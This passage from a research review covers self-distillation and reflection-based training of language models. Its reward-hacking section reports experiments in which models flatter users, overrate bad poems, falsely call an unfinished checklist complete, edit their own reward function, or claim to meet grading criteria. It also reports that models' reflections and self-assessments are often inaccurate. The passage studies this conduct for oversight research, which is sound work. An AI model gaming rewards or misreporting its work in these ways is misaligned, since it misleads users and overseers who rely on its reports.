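Even when self-distillation improves a model, the privileged information may not be responsible. Adhinarta and colleagues, who found that SDPO's coding gains didn't carry over to new problems, also examined the source of OPSD's gains in mathematics. In the original OPSD experiments, the teacher differed from the student in two ways. It had the reference solution, and it wrote long reasoning before answering (thinking mode).

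Adhinarta and colleagues varied both. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics competitions when it answers without thinking. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher thinks | Teacher doesn't think |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| One for a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

Providing the correct solution worked no better than providing an irrelevant one, and providing no solution worked best. The student had learned to reason at length even with its thinking mode off. Its answers often contained an end-of-thinking marker, although the prompt had already closed the thinking block. Plain fine-tuning on the reference solutions reached 50.0%, more than any version of OPSD.

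The researchers also compared OPSD's initial updates with the reward gradient on new problems. On the Qwen models, the updates from all 24 OPSD variants pointed slightly away from the reward gradient, with cosine similarities between −0.07 and −0.21. But some of those variants still improved the student substantially, so this measurement predicts the outcome poorly when a model gains by adopting a different style.

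### Losing second thoughts

A teacher model that is given the solution does not need to express doubt as it reasons. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, varying amounts of help on 100 hard mathematics problems. The study counted how often the model used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

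| Help in the prompt | Correct (%) | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

One experiment tested whether the terse style does harm by fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without the solution left it at 51.0%. Filtering for correctness would not have removed any of the harmful answers. The student had learned to write as if it had the solution, and when it didn't, it no longer detected its own mistakes.

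*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the role of doubt more directly by fine-tuning models on their own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. The same DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and models trained this way corrected themselves less often.

On-policy training had a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues applied SDPO to the DeepSeek model, its AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the self-teacher was given solutions without their reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO did well in chemistry because the questions there are similar enough for a short, confident style to work. Competition problems vary more, and a model needs to express uncertainty when a familiar approach fails.

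*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) locates the damage at forks, points where the reasoning could change direction. A teacher that has seen the solution suppresses the tokens that open a fork, whereas a teacher without privileged information encourages them. Thinking models are harmed most when they have a long budget, because that is when backtracking helps. Instruction-tuned models, which don't depend on long deliberation, benefit more reliably. Robert and Qader (2026) put the largest relative loss on thinking models at 17% in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the field.

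### Fewer kinds of solution

Losing forks reduces variety within an attempt, and self-distillation can also reduce variety between attempts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* shows this in a toy problem with 100 possible actions. Two separate groups of 25 actions earn the same reward, and the rest earn nothing. GRPO with any penalty for drifting from the original model learned to use both groups. Self-distillation settled on whichever group the model slightly preferred at the start, however strong the penalty.

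Robert and Qader report that self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success rate from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its best-of-16 rate from 83.6% to 78.5%. They also warn against measuring variety by the randomness of individual tokens. The self-distilled model's tokens were less predictable than those of a GRPO-trained model, yet it found fewer different solutions. Reward training can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds, so privileged information causes only part of this problem.

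One proposed remedy, *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), trains the student towards a blend of its own distribution and the teacher's, with more weight on its own where the two differ more. On questions from four sciences, this did better than SDPO and GRPO and kept the model's outputs more varied. But a large difference doesn't always mean leakage. In the `set` example, the two distributions differ most at the actual mistake, where the student most needs the correction.

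### New subjects and later tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first. After the mathematics stage it scored 56.4% on competition problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the sequence that score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the untrained model. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, the model did worse still, collapsing to near zero after the third subject. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

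Training on a single subject did less damage. The untrained model scored 62.9% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. SDPO with a frozen teacher lowered this score to between 58.7% and 61.6%, depending on the training subject, while GRPO kept it above 62%. Wang and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks moderately similar to the training subject. They suggest that these tasks are similar enough for the update to affect them but too different to benefit from it.

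SDPO improved scores in some other subjects, by suspiciously large amounts. Training on tool use raised the competition mathematics score from 32.7% to 47.7%, but it is very unlikely to have taught the model new mathematics. SDPO shortens answers, so perhaps more of them finished within the length limit. That might also help to explain why SDPO improved mathematics here but damaged it in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

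Part of the instability comes from how the teacher is updated. Wang and colleagues replaced the continuous 5% updates with a larger step every ten updates and froze the teacher in between. The teacher changed by about the same amount overall, but the average score after mathematics training rose from 65.3% to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher with a full copy of the student every ten updates gave 72.9%, slightly better than never updating it. The teacher can therefore keep up with the student as long as it doesn't pick up every temporary error.

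Researchers still disagree about whether self-distillation generally causes more forgetting than reward training. Hübotter and colleagues found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO after training on one task. Robert and Qader suggest that dense self-distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning but more than reward training, because models tend to forget more the further they move from their starting point. They acknowledge that Hübotter and colleagues' result contradicts this order. The results from the four-subject sequence are more relevant to an agent learning several tasks in turn.

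### Correcting for the hint

Another approach uses privileged information to generate successful attempts, then adjusts for the deployed model not having that information. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) trained on 595 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times each. The prompt includes the beginning of the correct solution as a hint, just long enough for at least one of eight attempts to succeed.

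The algorithm multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid g(x), y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the plain problem, $g(x)$ is the problem with the hint, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that made the attempt. A step that the model might have taken anyway keeps its credit. A step copied from the hint gets very little, because the model would rarely have produced it alone.

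When the correction is applied to whole attempts, and the model succeeds with probability $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, successes get an average weight of $p/q$ and failures get $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With $p = 1\%$ and $q = 50\%$, these are 0.02 and 1.98. Sixteen attempts with the hint produce about eight successes, which together count as 0.16 of a success. Sixteen attempts without it produce 0.16 successes on average, but usually none. An exact correction therefore replaces rare large updates with frequent small ones, without making the model learn more from a hard problem on average. The actual algorithm applies the ratio token by token, which makes the correction less severe but inexact.

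The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of mathematics problems. PrefixRL, BREAD and POPE also use parts of solutions as hints, but without this correction.

| Method | 7 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

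Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less able to transfer what they learn with a hint to problems without one. PrefixRL and BREAD fell below GRPO on the smaller models, but POPE didn't, and each of those models had only one training run. GRPO was also at a disadvantage because the training set contained only problems from which it could learn almost nothing. With 16 attempts per problem, Off-Context GRPO outperformed GRPO only on the largest model.

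### Do methods that imitate retries have the same faults?

ERL, R3L and Counterfactual Distillation also produce behaviour with extra text in the prompt, then train the model to repeat it without that text. They avoid one problem with SDPO, where a mistaken teacher can reinforce the wrong tokens in a failed attempt. ERL imitates a retry only if it earned a reward, so the reward checks the behaviour but not the reasoning behind it.

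That check doesn't protect against leakage or lost hesitation. The closest test is Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which also trained a model to imitate correct answers written with help, and the training severely damaged the model. But a reflection usually reveals much less than a full solution. In the same study, showing the model a solution without its reasoning removed only about an eighth of its words of doubt, so a short note about a mistake may do little harm, though a reflection that spells out every step of the solution is more dangerous.

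Robert and Qader borrow a useful rule from robotics for telling the two apart. Privileged information is safe if the student can work it out from the input it will have when deployed. A self-driving car can learn from a teacher that has an exact map of the scene, because the car's camera captures much of the same information. By this rule, a reflection saying that C is a hole is fairly safe, since C is visible on the board and always means the same thing. A reflection that gives the secret digits in a game of Mastermind is not safe, because nothing in the next game's prompt reveals them.

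Correcting for the hint, as Off-Context GRPO does, would guard against the Mastermind problem, but it could also remove much of ERL's benefit. Suppose a model wins a board 2% of the time alone and 50% of the time after writing down the rules. An exact correction would give successful retries an average weight of 0.04, whereas ERL imitates them at full weight. When the reflection contains a real discovery, the model should learn behaviour that was unlikely without it.

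There is much less evidence from interactive tasks than from mathematics. The clearest case is search, where self-distillation without written lessons left Zheng and colleagues' models almost unable to answer questions. Wang and colleagues and Adhinarta and colleagues also found serious losses in tool use, though choosing a function and filling in its settings is a much shorter task than a household task. The evidence from agents suggests a gain in variety rather than a loss, since Counterfactual Distillation raised the success rate for the best of 128 attempts on all five of its tasks.

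The studies of lost hesitation and the tests of Off-Context GRPO cover only mathematics. An agent in a game may need fewer written doubts because it can see when a move fails, or more if a wrong move can't be undone. A direct test would compare how often agents trained with ERL and GRPO change their plans after an unexpected observation.

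## Reward hacking and the reliability of reflections

A program can score 1 by fixing the bug or by only returning the answers the tests expect, so a developer who sees only scores can easily miss reward hacking. Written reflections offer a possible safeguard because a person or another model can read each lesson before it goes into the weights. This helps only if the lessons are true and cover what the model is learning.

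### Reading and steering the lessons

The best example of control through the text is a ROFT variant designed to produce faster solutions. Light and colleagues used the reflection prompt to ask for a more direct but still correct solution after each successful attempt. They left the starting model, the training tasks and the prompt for attempting tasks unchanged. Later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer turns than with standard ROFT, although neither version penalised length. With a length penalty, the designer would have had to decide how much correctness to give up for shorter attempts. Changing the reflection prompt shortened attempts without that decision, at least in the one run of each version that they compared.

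A developer could also discard bad lessons before training, but ROFT has no such filter. With up to 256 explanations per update, a run of 20 updates can produce about 5,000, so another model would have to review most of them.

### Reflections that describe an exploit

ERL rewards each reflection with the score of the retry that follows it, so it favours reflections that raise the score, whether or not they are true. Suppose a program has to sort any list, but the tests cover only three. A reflection that finds the bug and one that recommends returning the three expected outputs both get a reward of 1. Shi and colleagues saw similar shortcuts when the model reflected on its successes.

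In an early experiment, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether reflection makes exploits easier to learn. They gave GPT-4o-mini a series of tasks in which only cheating earns a high score. On each task, the model made attempts and then trained on the high-scoring ones before moving to the next task. In the baseline, every attempt was independent. In the reflection version, the model saw its low score, reflected and tried again, up to five times. Both versions had the same budget of output tokens. The table shows how many training examples each of three runs produced.

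| Way to score highly | Independent attempts | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user's philosophical views | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrate the user's bad poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Call an unfinished checklist complete, despite a note that the user will check | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Do the same without the note | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

Agreeing with the user is an easy exploit to find, so independent attempts produced more examples of it than reflection did for the same budget. Reflection helped mainly when the exploit was rare, just as it helps ERL when honest successes are rare.

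The last task was only a test, in which the model could edit its own reward function. In two of the three runs with reflection, the trained model did so, though very rarely and without reflecting first. The baseline never did, but only one baseline run and two reflection runs reached this test, because a run ended early if it produced fewer than ten examples.

Models also found exploits through reflection, without any training. Without the note, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did so in 2% of its sequences of attempts with reflection. The figure reached 97% for stronger models.

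In one transcript, the model truthfully reports that the checklist is unfinished. After a low score, it writes a plan to claim the opposite and carries it out. Reflection made it easier for the model to find the exploit, but it also left a plain record that a reader could have noticed before training. Because these tasks reward only cheating, they can't show how often a model would choose an exploit when an honest solution scores just as well.

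### Comparisons with reward-only training

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured reward hacking in ERL, SDPO or a similar method for language agents alongside reward-only training on the same exploitable tasks. The nearest is Biddulph and Carroll's comparison of GEPA with reinforcement learning, in which GEPA's lessons stay in the prompt. They used three environments with faulty rewards:

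- **Multiple-choice questions.** Half contain a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward then goes to that answer.
- **Users with delusional ideas.** Agreeing earns a reward if the user trusts AI, while for sceptical users the reward follows sensible criteria.
- **Word puzzles.** The user asks the model to criticise its own solution, but honest criticism can lead the grader to mark it down.

Both methods learned to exploit these rewards. An AI judge then looked for a clear statement of the exploit in GEPA's prompts and in the reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning. Among models that cheated often, the judge found more consistent and detailed statements in the prompts than in the reasoning. Deleting those statements from the prompts reduced the cheating and improved performance by the intended standard.

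The exploits were simple enough to carry out without reasoning, so the trained models had little need to mention them. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect the same advantage for complicated exploits, because reasoning often reveals those anyway. In most of the GEPA runs, they also told the prompt-writing model to look for exploits, because the models they tried seemed reluctant to suggest any. A smaller test without that instruction gave results in the same direction.

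These results may not carry over to methods that train the weights. In ERL, the model imitates the retry, which may contain an exploit that isn't described in the reflection. Someone reading only the reflections would then miss it.

There is more evidence about reward-only training on its own. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require several steps and tools. It reports substantially more hacking by DeepSeek-R1-Zero than by its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks, and links the difference to reinforcement learning.

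How a model learns from a teacher can also affect later reward hacking. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions, where a judge scores answers against a list of criteria. One model imitated answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the criteria, while the other learned by on-policy distillation. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of the first model's answers contained suspicious phrases, such as claims to have met the criteria, compared with 1.7% of the second's. When the judge regraded these answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. Neither model used reflections, but ERL also imitates outputs written with extra text in context, so the result is a reason to check its retries for similar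 phrases.

Distillation can fail in the same way without an outcome reward, since the teacher's probabilities take the reward's place. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a student whose training converged normally but optimised the wrong target, so its behaviour collapsed.

In image generation, by contrast, *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) argues that reflection leaves less room for reward hacking, because it trains the model towards a corrected version of one step instead of reinforcing everything in a high-scoring attempt. The corrections are changes to an image, not written lessons, so the argument applies to language agents only by analogy.

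Stored lessons can also perpetuate reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents that kept a memory across games tended to keep hacking once they started. In most of the games, hacking also became more common as difficulty increased, which matters because reflection has the most to offer on hard tasks.

### Whether reflections are true

A reflection that gets the facts wrong can mislead even a careful reader. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 review 1,821 attempts at six kinds of agent task and judge whether something had gone wrong, at which steps, and what the mistake was. Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but most of the attempts were failures, so always answering yes would have done well. Each model got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of attempts. Even when told which steps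 to look at, GPT-4.1 named the right type of mistake only 55.8% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45.1%. Only completely correct reflections were strongly associated with avoiding the same mistake later.

Some reflections are wrong about the task itself. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion logs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found 16 ALFWorld tasks in which the agent kept repeating itself. None of its 121 reflections on these tasks named the object it was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment had restated the correct task before every attempt.

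Dixit and colleagues then used a program to pick out failed and repeated actions and add them to the reflection prompt. This raised the share of reflections that named the right object to 86%. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks within ten tries, compared with two when it had no memory. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object every time but also solved only two tasks. Accurate reflections are not enough if the agent can't do the task, though a check like this one takes little compute and would still be useful for filtering training data.

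ERL's retries expose some false reflections, since advice about a tomato is unlikely to help the agent with a mug. But they can't expose a false explanation that comes with good advice. Suppose the agent forgets to cool the mug and then writes that the coffee machine rejects warm mugs, so the mug must go in the fridge first. The retry succeeds because the agent cools the mug, and training rewards the reflection, including the rule the agent invented.

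A reflection can also be right about the mistake and wrong about why the model made it. In ROFT's example of the Python library, the failing test shows that one renaming wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that the model had assumed it would be. Light and colleagues themselves warn against treating such explanations as faithful accounts of the model's internal reasoning. This may not affect performance, since the correction is useful either way, but it matters for oversight because a model's stated reason for an action is weak evidence of what led to it.

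### Training agents to judge their own success

Training can at least check whether a model correctly judges its own success. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) studies agents that write database queries, see the results and then state whether their answer is right. GRPO trains this judgment poorly because it gives the verdict the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. It therefore discourages agents from admitting failure when they have failed and encourages them to doubt answers that are correct.

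Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a small bonus when the verdict $s$ matches the outcome $r$:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[s = r]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a group of four attempts might get these advantages:

| Attempt | GRPO | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and says so | +1 | +1.09 |
| Succeeds but doubts it | +1 | +0.90 |
| Fails and admits it | −1 | −0.90 |
| Fails but claims success | −1 | −1.09 |

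An honest admission still gets a negative advantage here, but a smaller one. The bonus has a much larger effect when all the attempts fail. If the agent admits failure in half of them, the standard deviation is only 0.05, so the honest attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The agent can then learn to recognise failure from a group that would provide no training signal under GRPO, although it still doesn't learn how to succeed. When all attempts succeed, training discourages false doubts just as strongly.

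Zhu used the bonus for the first two thirds of training and then removed it because keeping it could lower accuracy. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as percentages averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Correct answers | Right, among answers marked wrong | Wrong, among answers marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 54.3 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 75.1 | 44.4 | 22.8 |
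| RefGRPO | 76.5 | 7.7 | 22.4 |

When the agent trained with RefGRPO marks an answer as wrong, the answer nearly always is wrong, but its judgments that an answer is correct are hardly more reliable than before. The paper's scores imply that it marked only about 1.6% of its answers as wrong, although 23.5% were. After training with GRPO, it marked about 6.6%. RefGRPO therefore made the warnings more reliable, but the agent caught only roughly 6% of its errors, down from 16%. A 3-billion-parameter model with a single turn did better, catching up to 30% of its errors with the bonus and 26% without it. Most errors still went unnoticed in both cases, which is usually a bigger problem for someone overseeing an agent than false alarms.

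Better verdicts helped when they replaced the reward. Zhu continued training 3-billion-parameter models with their own verdicts as the only reward. The model previously trained with GRPO soon approved almost all of its attempts, and its accuracy rose by only half a point. The model previously trained with RefGRPO improved from 67.1% to 69.9% accuracy, although it approved about 83% of its attempts, more than were correct.

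RetroAgent rewards a model for correctly predicting whether its attempt succeeded, but this may not encourage it to report failures accurately. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula multiplies this reward by the reward for the attempt itself, which is normally zero after a failure. The model would then earn nothing for correctly predicting failure and lose nothing by always predicting success. The bonus for partial progress also depends on the model's self-assessment, so if the model overrates certain kinds of failed attempt, training will make those failures more common.
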